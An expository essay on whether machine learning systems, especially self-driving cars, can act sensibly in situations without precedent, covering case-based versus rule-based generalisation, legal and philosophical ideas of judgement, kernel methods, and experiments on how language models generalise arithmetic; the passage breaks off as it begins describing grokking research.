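# Acting from similar past cases or by judgement: how machine learning systems handle situations without precedent

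## Past cases, rules and judgement: the question and its terms

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs acquire their behaviour from examples instead of from instructions that a person wrote. Generalisation is what a learned program does with inputs outside those examples. Most new inputs resemble old ones, and learned systems usually handle them well. People have long disputed whether they can do anything sensible in situations that have no close match among the examples. Driverless cars are the usual test, because they keep encountering scenes on the road that nobody recorded.

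In one such scene, a car approaches a red light at a junction. A police officer standing in the junction looks at the car and waves it through.

A car that works by matching would compare the scene with recorded scenes and copy what the driver did in the most similar one. The result depends on how the car measures similarity. If the colour of the light counts most, the closest matches are thousands of ordinary red lights, and the car stops. If the officer's gesture counts most, the closest matches are the few recordings with officers in them, and the car goes. Gomes reported in MIT Technology Review in 2014 that Google's car detected pedestrians as moving, column-shaped blurs of pixels. Prakken, in *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, quotes that report and infers that such a car may avoid hitting the officer but still fail to obey.

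Dutch law handles the same situation by rule. Prakken explains that Article 82 of the traffic regulations obliges road users to follow instructions that a recognisable official gives by word or gesture, and that Article 84 puts those instructions above signals and rules. He also shows how to encode this for a machine by adding the condition "and no exception applies" to each ordinary rule and listing the exceptions, such as an officer's instruction, separately. A car programmed with these articles needs no recording of a driver obeying an officer, but it still needs to recognise an officer.

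Judgement needs a separate name only where neither matching nor rules give an answer. Suppose the officer in the junction waves the car on, but a colleague on the far side holds up her palm, and no driver in the recordings ever met this situation. Article 84 ranks officers above lights but doesn't settle a disagreement between two officers. A sensible person asks what each officer is trying to achieve. The man in the junction wants the lane clear because an ambulance is stuck behind the car, and his colleague wants traffic kept away because someone lies injured on the road beyond. The right move, which neither gesture indicates on its own, is to roll forward out of the ambulance's path and stop well short of the raised palm.

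### How a learned driving system works

Cameras produce a stream of raw readings, as do radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) on many cars. A neural network, a long chain of adjustable arithmetic operations, turns these readings into a representation, which is a list of numbers that stands for the scene. The system in effect compares scenes by comparing their representations. A policy then maps what the system observes to an action, such as a planned path for the next few seconds. Some developers build separate modules for detecting objects, predicting their movement and planning. Others train an end-to-end driving model, a single network that turns sensor input into a planned path.

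Much of the training is imitation learning. The data are pairs of an observation $o_i$ and the action $a_i$ that a human driver took, and training adjusts the network's numbers $\theta$ to shrink the total mismatch

$$\sum_i \ell\big(\pi_\theta(o_i),\, a_i\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta(o)$ is the policy's action for observation $o$, and $\ell$ measures how far that action lies from the driver's. Nothing in the sum records why the driver acted. A driver who goes on red because an officer waved contributes one pair among millions, with no note of the reason, and the network can reduce its total mismatch a great deal while getting that pair wrong.

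Simulation provides some of the situations missing from recordings of human driving. In a simulator, the policy controls the car, so its small errors lead it into positions that no careful human driver got into, and developers can correct or penalise what it does there. They can also stage events too rare or too dangerous to record.

### Three ways to generalise

Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, sort artificial intelligence methods into statistical, knowledge-informed and instance-based families. This classifies systems by how they are built, but the dispute about unfamiliar situations concerns how a system arrives at a particular output, and a single network might arrive at different outputs in different ways.

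*Case-based generalisation* means choosing an output for a new input by its similarity to particular training examples. The examples may be stored explicitly, as in nearest-neighbour methods, which find the closest stored items and copy their labels, or they may be encoded in a network's weights during training. Either way, the output depends on those examples. For a driving system, if the drivers in the examples had acted differently, the output for the new scene would differ too.

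*Rule-based generalisation* means applying a learned or written rule that gives the right output even when the training data contained no similar example. A child who understands long addition can add two numbers that nobody has added before.

*Judgement-based generalisation* means working out what to do in a new situation from the aims, causes and interests involved, when no precedent or rule settles it. The reasoning about the ambulance and the injured person is an example.

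The line between using cases and using judgement is less clear than these definitions suggest. *Reasoning with Legal Cases* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2019) discusses Katharina Stevens's account of how judges use precedent. In one model, the judge extracts a rule from the old case alone and applies it to the new one. In the other, she considers both cases together, and anything about either may turn out to be a relevant difference. This second kind of reasoning starts from a past case but consists mostly of deciding which similarities matter. From here on, "case-based generalisation" refers only to the narrower procedure, in which training fixes the measure of similarity before the system encounters the new situation.

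### What makes a situation unprecedented

Every situation is new in some respect, but a situation is *unprecedented* only if no training example is close to it in the respects that decide the right action. In the simple scene, those respects are roughly that a person with authority over traffic is telling this car to move, and that the way is clear. The officer's identity, the clouds and the van's number plate may also be new, but they don't affect whether to go, so they don't make the scene unprecedented. The two-officer version adds two relevant respects, the conflict between the instructions and the purpose of each.

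Under this definition, whether a scene is unprecedented depends on the training data. A scene can be unprecedented for one company's cars and routine for another's, and it stops being unprecedented once the training set includes enough recordings of it. Someone must decide before the test which features of a scene determine the action, because a tester who decides after watching the car fail can always find a feature that was new.

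Three neighbouring ideas get mixed up with this one.

An officer waving cars through a red light is *rare* per mile driven, but a large fleet may have filmed it thousands of times. A common situation can also be missing from a car's recordings. Prakken cites a Dutch court's remark that in a big city like Amsterdam it is not unusual for cyclists to ride in the dark without lights. A car whose recordings all come from places where cyclists use lights could have no precedent for this.

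An input is *out of distribution* if it comes from a different source or range than the training data. Ilievski and colleagues point out that the main mathematical theories of generalisation assume that new data resemble the training data, and that there is no general guarantee when they do not. The term is broader than "unprecedented". If a new camera films the officer through drizzle, the pixels fall outside the training range, while the right action and the precedents for it stay the same. The car may still fail there, but that would be a failure of perception, from which we would learn little about its judgement.

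A task can be *hard* even when it has thousands of precedents and a clear aim. Turning across three lanes of fast traffic at dusk, for example, is difficult for anyone. The same is true in law. Lucy (2023), in *Algorithms and adjudication*, observes that the law on a tax question can be absolutely clear while applying it takes long calculations about assets and income. Lawyers do not mean this kind of difficulty when they call something a "hard case".

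### Where the idea of judgement comes from

In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, the oldest source, the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant defines understanding as the faculty of rules and judgement as the faculty of telling whether something falls under a given rule. A further rule cannot replace judgement, because somebody would then have to decide whether the case falls under that rule, and so on without end. For example, to follow the rule "Obey police officers", a person must be able to tell who is an officer. If a second rule says that officers wear uniform, the person must still decide whether a yellow jacket over jeans is a uniform. At some point a person has to see that a rule applies without consulting another one. Kant concluded that judgement is "a peculiar talent which can be practised only, and cannot be taught", and that a physician or a judge may know excellent rules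 and still make mistakes in applying them.

If anything, the argument supports learning from examples. A trained network that labels a figure "officer" does so without a list of written criteria, so it stops the regress in its own way. Kant held that the one great benefit of examples is that they sharpen judgement. He also warned that they accustom us to use rules "rather as formulas than as principles", which fits imitation learning rather well.

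*Kant's Theory of Taste* (Allison, 2001) sets out a further distinction from Kant's later work. Judgement is determinative when it places a particular case under a given rule, and reflective when it has only the case and must find the rule. Recognising the officer is a determinative task. The two-officer junction is closer to a reflective one, and the sceptic about learned systems has most to say about cases of that kind.

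Courts regularly face such situations and have terms for them. In Lucy's account, a hard case arises when the facts are agreed but the law is in doubt. Sometimes no legal proposition clearly applies. Before *Donoghue v Stevenson* in 1932, for example, it was unclear whether a manufacturer owed a duty of care to the eventual consumer. Sometimes two propositions conflict, as in *Riggs v Palmer* (1889), where valid wills must take effect but nobody may profit from their own wrong. In other cases, judges agree on the proposition but dispute its meaning. Judges then argue from consistency with settled rules, coherence with the wider principles of the legal system, and the consequences of ruling either way. Lucy calls judgement a necessary response to the law's relative indeterminacy, and holds that competent judges can weigh the same arguments and reach different answers. Once a final appeal court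 has ruled, the hard case can become an easy one, much as a recorded scene becomes a precedent.

Traffic law tries to leave little room for judgement, because people coordinating at speed need clear and precise rules. Prakken cites the legal theorist Neil MacCormick for the view that reasoning from first principles is undesirable in traffic. Other drivers cannot predict a car that improvises. The Dutch code still has an open clause, Article 5 of the Road Traffic Act, which forbids endangering or impeding traffic. It applies to dangerous behaviour that no specific rule covers, and it overrides specific rules when following them would cause danger. Prakken doubts that a machine could apply such a general clause by formal rules, because formal methods do not detect that a new exception is needed unless a programmer has already included it.

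Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, used "judgment" for something much larger. In his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* he contrasted it with "reckoning", which he described in *Reckoning and Judgment*, a talk on the same theme, as the calculative rationality that computers excel at. He was criticizing both the older AI of written symbols and the newer AI of trained networks. The University of Toronto, where he taught, summarized the book's idea of judgment as "dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". In *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, Pamuk (2023) objects that this conception is highly idealized and that, although it may be a fair standard for intelligence, it gives no clear answer about when and how to deploy a machine. The objection seems right for driving, since many licensed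 drivers would fall short of Smith's standard. Lucy also notes that the legal sense in which he himself uses the word is much narrower than Smith's.

A tester can check only part of judgement in a machine. The car's action should change if the officer's wave becomes a raised palm and nothing else changes, but not if only the colour of his gloves changes. The tester can also remove any junctions with two disagreeing officers from the training data, retrain the system, and see what the car does, or ask the system to predict what happens to the ambulance if the car stays put. Because good judges disagree, the test scenes should be ones where competent drivers would mostly agree, or the score should depend on outcomes, such as whether the ambulance got through. These tests don't measure ethical commitment or whether anything matters to the machine. A correct action alone also proves little, since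 the car may have had a precedent that the tester overlooked.

### The sceptical argument and the main reply

The case against relying on learned systems in unfamiliar situations has three premises:

1. A learned system acts as the most similar example in its training data suggests.
2. Some situations have no relevantly similar example.
3. Acting well in those situations takes judgement.

If all three hold, a learned system will sometimes act badly, or act well only by luck. The best-known proponent of this argument about driverless cars is the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. His *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes*, written just after California let Cruise and Waymo operate around the clock across San Francisco in August 2023, reprints an interview he gave in 2016. In the interview he said the cars were terrific in clear weather in Palo Alto but struggled with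 anything they had not seen, because "the systems are just memorizing things". He gave the example of a parade, where a person with little experience of parades sees the crowd and decides to stop and wait, but a car may fail to recognise a mass of people that does not match what it has stored about individual people.

The parade supports the claim about similarity better than the claim about judgement. A car that detects the crowd needs only the rule "Do not drive into a crowd" to stop. The need for judgement is more plausible when stopping can do harm, as at the two-officer junction, which is designed so that a car that stays put blocks an ambulance. Marcus offered anecdotes as evidence, but some of them show a communications problem, such as the cars that stalled because they had lost contact with their operators. He also conceded that snow and rain were less of a problem than in 2016,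 so some former edge cases had become ordinary.

The main reply starts from that concession and holds that, with enough data, situations without precedent become too rare to matter. Google's self-driving project took roughly this position in a 2016 report that Prakken quotes. Its engineers gave the car a basic ability to notice other road users and unfamiliar things, and relied on "lots of practice" in varied conditions for the rest. Whether practice can cover enough of the situations a car meets depends on how quickly new kinds of scene keep appearing.

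A subtler version of the reply relies on representation. In the sceptic's opening premise, "most similar" means similar as the network measures it, while in the next premise "relevantly similar" means similar in what decides the action. With a good representation, cases that are similar in the first sense would also be similar in the second. If one number in the representation tracked "someone with authority is telling this car to move", then an officer on a horse in an unfamiliar uniform would lie close to every officer in the recordings, and matching would give the right answer. Ilievski and colleagues say that instance-based models hold up when the data shift "provided an adequate representation is available".

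That proviso matters because the network learns its representation from the same recordings, so training pushes it to separate officers from pedestrians only if the difference affected what drivers did often enough. What counts as similar can also change with the setting. Ilievski and colleagues cite William Labov's finding that people call the same vessel a bowl when the context is soup and a vase when it is flowers. In law, judges facing a novel case draw analogies between everyday facts, which takes broad common-sense knowledge. Atkinson and Bench-Capon wrote in 2019 that machines were likely to remain unable to do this. They were mainly considering hand-built symbolic systems, and models trained on much of the written record have since made their forecast look much less safe.

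Human drivers are not a clear counterexample to the reply either. Ilievski and colleagues say that people can generalise from a few samples because they have a lifetime of experience and strong prior expectations about physics and behaviour. Someone who has never seen two officers disagree at a junction has still seen ambulances, raised palms and colleagues working at cross purposes, mostly while not driving.

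## How similarity to stored examples produces an action

The simplest case-based method is the nearest neighbour rule, which copies the action from the stored scene closest to the current one. The designer supplies only the recordings and a way to measure the distance between scenes.

### Nearest neighbour and its guarantee

Crude as it is, the rule comes with a strong guarantee. Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, compared its error rate $R$ with the Bayes rate $R^*$, the lowest error rate that any rule could reach from the same inputs. The Bayes rate is above zero whenever the same input can go with different answers, as when two drivers facing the same amber light do different things. For a choice between two answers, and with a number of stored cases that grows without limit, they proved that

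$$R^* \le R \le 2R^*(1-R^*).$$

The error is therefore at most twice the best possible. Suppose that 90% of drivers stop in scenes of a certain kind. The best rule always predicts a stop and is wrong 10% of the time. With unlimited data, the nearest stored scene is practically identical to the new one, so the drivers in the two scenes are in effect random draws from the same population. Copying the stored driver is wrong when one stops and the other goes, which happens in $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 18\%$ of cases. Cover (1982), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, remarked that in this sense the nearest neighbour contains half the classification information in an infinite sample.

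The original proof required some conditions on how the data are distributed. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, showed that the same limit holds for every distribution, still assuming that the new case and the stored ones are independent draws from a single source.

Because of that assumption, the guarantee does not hold where data are absent. The argument requires the nearest stored scene to become practically identical to the new one, which happens only in the support of the distribution, the region where data keep arriving. *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification* (2014) describes Cover and Hart's condition as applying to points in the support. If a source never produces a junction with two disagreeing officers, a billion more recordings from it will not bring the nearest neighbour any closer. The rule still copies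 its answer from the nearest scene, and nothing in the output marks that answer as a guess.

The bound also applies only to the error rate averaged over all scenes. If one scene in a million is of an unfamiliar kind, the rule can get every one of those wrong and raise its overall error rate by only one in a million.

### Weighted averages and the choice of similarity

Copying a single driver is risky if that driver was careless. A kernel-weighted average consults all the stored cases and gives the more similar ones more influence. If $K(x, x_i)$ is the kernel, the function that gives the similarity between the new scene $x$ and stored scene $x_i$, and $y_i$ is the recorded action, the output is

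$$\hat{y}(x) = \frac{\sum_i K(x, x_i)\, y_i}{\sum_i K(x, x_i)}.$$

A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $K = \exp(-d^2/2h^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between the scenes and the width $h$ sets how far away a case can lie and still matter. Where many stored cases are close, the weighted average smooths out individual mistakes. Far from all the data, it can reduce almost entirely to copying the nearest neighbour, even though that neighbour is least informative there. For example, if the two closest cases lie 10 and 11 widths away, both kernel values are tiny, but dividing each by the sum of all kernel values makes the weights add to one, and the closer case outweighs the other by about 36,000 to 1.

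Adding numbers to the earlier example of an officer waving a car through a red light shows how much the action depends on the kernel. In this version, the memory holds only two cases, and the similarities are invented for illustration.

| Stored case | Driver's action | Similarity by appearance | Similarity by who controls the junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light, no officer | Stopped | 0.9 | 0.2 |
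| Green light, officer waving | Proceeded | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Weight for proceeding | | 0.4/1.3 = 0.31 | 0.9/1.1 = 0.82 |

A car that takes the action with more weight stops if it compares scenes by appearance, and goes if it compares them by who controls the junction. The recordings and the formula are the same in both columns, so the choice of similarity does all the work. (If the output were a speed, with 0 km/h for the first driver and 30 for the second, the appearance-based average would be about 9 km/h. The car would creep into the junction, which neither driver did.)

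The philosopher Nelson Goodman objected to this dependence in his 1970 essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity", calling similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack", in a passage quoted in Evolving Thoughts' *Similarity* (2010). He argued, among other things, that if any set of things counts as a property, then any two things in a world of $n$ things share exactly $2^{n-2}$ properties, because each of the other $n-2$ things can be in or out of a set that contains both. Every pair has the same number of properties in common, so no two things are more alike than any other two. A claim that two scenes are similar means nothing until somebody specifies which respects count and how much each one matters. The respects also vary with the setting, as in the earlier example of the bowl and the vase.

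The psychologist Amos Tversky showed that similarity becomes a perfectly definite quantity once the respects are on the table. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of relevant features of two things, and $f$ measures how salient a set of features is, their similarity is

$$s(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A \setminus B) - \beta f(B \setminus A),$$

which rewards shared features and penalises those that only one of them has. As Evolving Thoughts points out, though, such a measure gives back only what somebody put into it. Whoever lists "who controls the junction" as a feature and gives it a heavy weight has already done most of the thinking about the officer. In a hand-built system an engineer does that, and in a neural network it is left to training.

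### Adapting a past case

The researchers who built case-based programs by hand in the 1980s and 1990s did not expect copying a stored solution to be enough. *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994) describes a cycle of four steps: retrieve the most similar case, reuse its solution, revise that solution, and retain the result as a new case.

Some programs retrieve past cases by surface features. Others, such as PROTOS, use general knowledge of the subject to explain why features that look different play the same role. A program can then reuse a case by transforming the old solution or by replaying the reasoning that led to it. Replaying requires the stored case to include that reasoning, with the alternatives considered and the grounds for choosing among them. Recordings of human drivers do not include this information.

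Revision means evaluating the proposed solution and repairing it if it fails. Evaluation usually happens outside the program, when someone tries the solution in the world or a teacher checks it. CHEF, a program that devised recipes, evaluated them internally by running each one through a simulation. When a recipe failed to meet a goal, CHEF used causal knowledge to explain why and added steps that removed the cause.

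Judgement would enter here. At the junction with two officers, the retrieved solution may well be "stop, as at other red lights". To correct it, a system has to work out that a stopped car traps the ambulance, then look for a move that serves both officers' aims. The retrieved case provides neither the problem nor the fix, and a car cannot safely test a plan by trying it out, so the system needs some way to predict the consequences. A plain imitation policy has no such step. It goes from scene to action in a single pass and retains new cases, if at all, only in the next round of training.

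CASEY, a program for diagnosing heart disease, used both past cases and a causal model of heart failure. It tried the cases first. If they did not give a correct solution, it used the model and stored the answer as a new case. The cases therefore held answers that another process had worked out earlier. The causal model was slow, and Aamodt and Plaza describe the case-based part as essentially a way to speed the program up.

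Case-based systems can still outperform rule-based ones in some settings. The shipbuilding division of General Dynamics wanted help choosing and fitting valves where its standard procedures gave no answer. Its first system used rules and proved brittle and hard to maintain. A case-based replacement handled 20,000 of these problems between December 1990 and September 1991 and cut their cost by about 10%. The problems recurred, so the system had precedents to draw on.

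### Scoring actions by their past results

A kernel average copies what people did and takes no account of how it turned out. The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, proposed a theory of choice in which results count. They meant it for people who face uncertainty without any list of possible outcomes or their probabilities. Each remembered case is a triple $(q, a, r)$: a problem, the act that somebody chose, and the result. Facing a new problem $p$ with memory $M$, the decision maker gives each act the score

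$$U(a) = \sum_{(q,a,r) \in M} s(p,q)\, u(r)$$

and takes the act with the highest. Here $s(p,q)$ is the similarity of the two problems, between 0 and 1, and $u(r)$ says how good the result was. The sum for each act covers only the cases in which someone chose that act.

Suppose the car's memory gains a third case, in which a driver stopped although an officer was waving and so blocked an ambulance. Its similarity to the present scene, judged by who controls the junction, is 0.9. A car that averages actions treats this case as one more example of stopping, so the weight for proceeding drops from 0.82 to 0.9/2.0 = 0.45, and the car now stops. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, with +1 for a good result and −1 for a bad one, the same case counts against stopping. Stopping scores 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7 and proceeding scores 0.9, so the car proceeds.

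If no remembered case is similar, every act scores zero, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one act to another. An act that nobody in memory has tried also scores zero. *Case-Based Optimization* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1996) interprets this default as an aspiration level, the result below which the decision maker starts to look for something else. As long as some familiar act scores above zero, the decision maker stays with acts of that kind. Once all the familiar acts score below zero, the decision maker picks an untried act arbitrarily.

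This can lead a car to choose a dangerous act. Suppose its memory holds one faintly similar case, with similarity 0.05, in which stopping turned out badly. Stopping then scores −0.05, so it ranks below reversing at speed or mounting the pavement, which score 0 because nobody has tried them. A variant of the theory divides the similarities for each act by their total, as a kernel average does. But then, if an act has only one stored case, a good result counts as much when the case is faintly similar as when it matches perfectly.

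Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a decision maker who follows their theory and faces the same choice repeatedly will eventually take the best act almost every time, provided that the aspiration level moves towards the best average result so far and occasionally jumps above it. The jumps make the decision maker try other acts. Like Cover and Hart's theorem, this guarantee depends on endless repetition, so it doesn't apply to a car that gets one attempt at an unfamiliar junction.

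Gilboa and Schmeidler themselves call assigning zero to untried acts "not very plausible" in *Act similarity in case-based decision theory* (1997), where they instead define similarity between pairs of a problem and an act. In their example, a New York driver who keeps left is doing much the same thing as a London driver who keeps right, so someone who once made the New York mistake could avoid the London one without ever having driven there. This seems right, but only because the similarity measure now contains the rule about which side is correct in each city.

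They also allow a memory to include other people's stories, and even hypothetical cases that express a belief about what would have happened. The theory can handle the two officers by using hypothetical cases, but something other than memory has to produce those cases. *Theories and Cases in Decisions under Uncertainty* (Gilboa, Minardi and Samuelson, 2020) sets out a later model in which the decision maker puts weight on general theories as well as on similar past cases.

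### Neural networks as kernel machines

Domingos (2020) argued in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* that a neural network also acts, in effect, by comparing new cases with stored examples. This is less obvious than for the methods above, which all keep their cases, because a network keeps only its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

A kernel machine is a model whose output is a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, plus a constant. Gradient descent is the standard way to train a network: it adjusts the weights $w$ in many small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the error on the training examples. Domingos proved that, as the steps become infinitely small, the trained model's output $y$ for an input $x$ is

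$$y(x) = \sum_i a_i K(x, x_i) + b, \qquad K(x, x_i) = \int_{c(t)} \nabla_w y(x) \cdot \nabla_w y(x_i)\, dt.$$

The gradient at $x$, written $\nabla_w y(x)$, is a list with one entry per weight, giving how much the output for $x$ would change if that weight rose slightly. In a training step, each example $x_i$ shifts the weights along the gradient at $x_i$, by an amount that depends on how wrong the network still is on that example. This shift also changes the output for $x$, in proportion to the dot product of the two gradients (the sum of their entry-by-entry products). The correction therefore carries over to $x$ if the same weights affect both outputs in the same way, but has no effect on the output for $x$ if the two outputs depend on different weights.

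Adding up these changes from the first step to the last gives the formula. The term $b$ is the output of the untrained network, and $a_i$ reflects how wrong the network was about example $i$, averaged over training. The curve $c(t)$ is the path the weights follow. The gradients change along this path, so the similarity between two scenes builds up over the whole of training. Two networks that learn from the same recordings but start from different weights can end up with different kernels.

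Domingos took the theorem to mean that a network's weights are a superposition of the training examples. He said it helps to explain why performance can collapse as inputs move away from the nearest example, and it led him to doubt the common view that deep learning discovers new representations. If he is right, the sceptic about driverless cars has something close to a proof that a learned system acts according to the training examples most similar to its input.

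### What the theorem leaves open

The algebra is short and holds under its assumptions, but it doesn't carry those conclusions.

Similarity in the theorem's sense need not fall with distance. For a linear model, as Domingos notes, the path kernel amounts to the dot product of the inputs. Suppose the model $y = wx$ starts at $w = 0$ and is trained on one example, $x = 1$ with $y = 2$. Training brings $w$ to 2, so the model outputs 200 for $x = 100$. The example has a hundred times as much influence on the output at $x = 100$ as on the output at $x = 1$. The model is a kernel machine, and it extrapolates perfectly if the true relation is a straight line. Domingos also observes that the peaks of a sine wave are all close together in terms of gradients, however far apart they are as inputs. How a kernel machine behaves far from its data depends on the kernel. With a Gaussian kernel, the sum shrinks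 toward zero and the output returns to the constant.

Another difficulty is that the coefficients $a_i$ and $b$ in the theorem depend on the query $x$, as Domingos acknowledges in a remark after the proof. In an ordinary kernel machine, they are fixed once training ends. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find this dependence hard to interpret, and show that the network's rate of change at each moment of training is exactly a kernel machine. The finished network is the accumulation of those changes. The dependence on $x$ matters because almost any function can take the form $\sum_i a_i(x) K(x,x_i) + b(x)$ if the coefficients may vary freely with $x$. The substance of the theorem is its account of how each example changed the output during training, and the resemblance to a kernel machine adds little.

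The kernel is also learned. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021) distinguishes idealised networks with infinitely wide layers, which work as kernel methods and learn no representations, from networks of finite width, which do learn them. It treats the infinite network only as a starting point for studying real ones. Selection among existing features may be enough to produce the right action, even if gradient descent does no more than select among features that the network's design already provides, as Domingos would argue. In the officer example, the car went from the wrong action to the right one only because its similarities changed.

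Courtois and colleagues trained a small network to tell whether the middle position in a row of 64 lay between two marks. Ordinary distance between rows does not determine the answer. After training by plain gradient descent on 1,024 of the 2,016 possible rows, the network got all 2,016 right. When they mapped the gradients, the rows fell into three groups: both marks to the left of the middle, both to the right, and one on each side. Training had produced a measure of similarity organised by what decides the answer. The unseen rows were scattered among the seen ones, so the experiment did not test whether the network could go beyond the training range.

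In another of their experiments, a network had to fill in the stretches between alternate marks in a row of 128 positions. The exact rule is to switch between "outside" and "inside" at every mark. After training on 10,000 rows with ten marks each, the network's error on 100,000 rows with twenty marks was about $10^{-7}$, so it had learned the rule. This worked only because the researchers had designed the network's structure to fit the task. When they enlarged one of its filters, training no longer reached the solution. When they added many more layers, training reached an approximate solution, whose error grew from about $10^{-4}$ on rows with four marks to $10^{-2}$ on rows with twenty.

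They found a similar limit in a standard image network trained on 10,000 examples to fill in the outlines of shapes. Its output overlapped the correct answer by 99.8%, and it handled some tricky new shapes, but the overlap fell to 51% on a much more convoluted one. Courtois and colleagues take this as support for Domingos, and conclude that networks learn only from similarity and can offer no guarantee of extrapolating. The lack of a guarantee is well supported. But the claim that networks learn *only* from similarity is hard to reconcile with the network that went from ten marks to twenty, unless "similarity" is broad enough to include following a rule. The image network's failure also doesn't follow from the theorem, because the researchers trained it with a more elaborate method than gradient descent, and they could not derive a version of the theorem for Adam, a widely used method of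 that kind.

The theorem supports the sceptic's argument less than its title suggests. Every output of a trained network comes from its examples and its starting point, but this is also true of a network that has learned to add. The two kinds of generalisation differ in how widely an output's dependence is spread across the examples. A case-based output depends on a few similar recordings, while a learned rule about officers should still hold after any small group of recordings is removed. An experiment is needed to tell which kind a given network uses.

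## Do trained networks rely on similar cases? Experiments that remove or change them

Researchers can test whether a network relies on similar cases by deleting every example close to a question from the training data, retraining the network, and checking whether it still answers the question correctly.

Such a test can be hard to interpret. The experimenters have to guess which examples count as close, and if they guess wrong, the network may succeed by using similar cases they left in. They also delete the examples before training, so the test compares two networks. If the network trained on the reduced data fails, then training required the missing examples. But the network trained on all the data may have used those examples to learn a rule, in which case it no longer depends on any small group of them.

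### A hole in the addition table

Arithmetic suits the test because nobody disputes the right rule and it is easy to say which problems are close to each other. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) worked mainly with GPT-2 and GPT-2-medium, language models from 2019 with 124 million and 355 million adjustable weights. They fine-tuned them (trained them further on new data) on five tasks: ordinary addition, addition in base 9, addition that keeps only the remainder after division by 113, the formula $a + 2b + 3$, and word problems about how many chickens and rabbits have a given number of heads and legs. Each problem contains two numbers, so the roughly 10,000 problems in a task can be laid out on a grid.

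Models trained on a random 70% of the grid solved all the other problems. Hu and colleagues then left out a single square of 441 problems, such as all the sums in which both numbers are from 40 to 60, and trained models on the rest. Although this was over 95% of the grid, the models failed in the interior of the square. They still answered correctly near its edges, where training problems were close by.

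The hole appeared wherever the researchers put the square. It also appeared when they repeated some training problems so that every number and digit was equally common, and when they enlarged both the grid and the square to give the model 25 times as much data.

When GPT-2 wrote out its working column by column on a "scratchpad", it failed on a different set of problems. It could solve 42 + 43 but not 47 + 48, although both were in the square of problems removed from training. The second sum requires adding 4, 4 and a carried 1 in the tens column, and every problem containing that step had been removed. The training problems included 4 + 4 many times in the units column, but the model still failed to add the carried 1 to get 9.

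Hu and colleagues take this as further evidence of reliance on cases, but their own definition allows another reading. They count a model as following rules if it needs only a finite set of basic steps that a reasonable training set can cover. Column addition has 200 such steps (ten digits by ten digits, with or without a carry), and deleting the square also removed some of them from the training set. The scratchpad model seems more likely to have learned the procedure but not every entry in the addition table.

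### Larger models

GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and the evidence changes with larger models. Hu and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model with seven billion weights, on base-9 addition only. When they trained it from scratch, it scored 30.2% inside the missing square, against 92% under a random split. A version with numbers up to 700 reached 100% under a random split but still failed much of its square. It correctly gave 400 + 388 = 788, but answered 500 for 400 + 400. The right answer is 800, only one more than 788, because 400 comes right after 388 in base 9.

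When they instead fine-tuned Llama, which had already been trained on a large amount of text, no clear hole appeared. The hole returned when they replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I, even though this leaves the rule unchanged. They suspect that the earlier training taught the model patterns that work for ordinary digits, but not a general ability to learn rules. The model's accuracy also fell as the numbers grew longer, from 92% on four-digit sums to 51% on six-digit sums.

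The largest model Hu and colleagues tested, GPT-3.5, scored 97.5% on a square of problems left out of training, which held nearly a fifth of all the problems, compared with almost 100% under a random split. They still count this as case-based because the remaining errors cluster in the square, and they suggest that stronger models can use more distant cases. That interpretation seems strained, because many of the sums GPT-3.5 got right differed from every training problem by more than a hundred in at least one of the two numbers. If cases that remote count as similar, it is hard to say what result would show that a model had learned the rule.

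The same experiment is hard to run on a current frontier model because it would require retraining the model without part of its data. A weaker check is to write problems that are unlikely to have similar cases in the training data. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) gave language models tasks in invented languages, with rules such as one that changes word order according to parity. Searches of eight large text collections found none of the distinctive prompts or answers. For one task, which consists of about 17 instructions, the searches found a paraphrase of only one instruction. The study also reports, for two tasks, that short-range word statistics could not predict the answers. When the researchers put some of the prompts into a search engine, its AI summary apparently tried to follow the rules instead of summarising web pages. These results rule out copying the answers word for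 word, but they leave open whether a model draws on similar puzzles about other languages, as a human linguist would.

### Teaching a model to recite the rule

Hu and colleagues also tried to fix the problem with rule-following fine-tuning, which puts a rule in the prompt, such as a short program for adding two numbers digit by digit. The model learns to quote the relevant line at each step, carry it out, and write down the new value of every variable.

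The models trained on numbers of one to five digits and were tested on longer ones. GPT-3.5 needed only 100 training examples to stay above 95% accuracy on 12-digit sums, over 40 percentage points better than with a scratchpad. Llama-2-7B reached about 91% on nine-digit sums, where the scratchpad version scored below 40%. The models nearly always picked the right line of the program they were following, but sometimes executed it incorrectly, for example by deleting two digits from a list instead of one.

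The researchers then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Accuracy fell most when the model no longer recited each line of the program before applying it. Removing the program from the prompt made little difference as long as the model still recited the lines, so it had evidently learned them by then.

The result shows that a network can apply a rule well beyond its examples, though a person wrote the rule and designed the training text for that one task. *Beyond Single-Task* (2025) extended the method to 88 tasks and found that a model trained to follow many rules learned new ones better and could do more with a single worked example. A driving system trained this way might reliably apply the article that puts an officer's signal above a red light, but no rule covers the junction where two officers disagree.

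### A network that found its own algorithm

Some networks have found a rule that nobody programmed into them. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues examined the inner workings of a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that had learned to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 113. Such networks first memorise the training sums while failing on all others. Much later, with no new data, they start to get the others right, a pattern called grokking.

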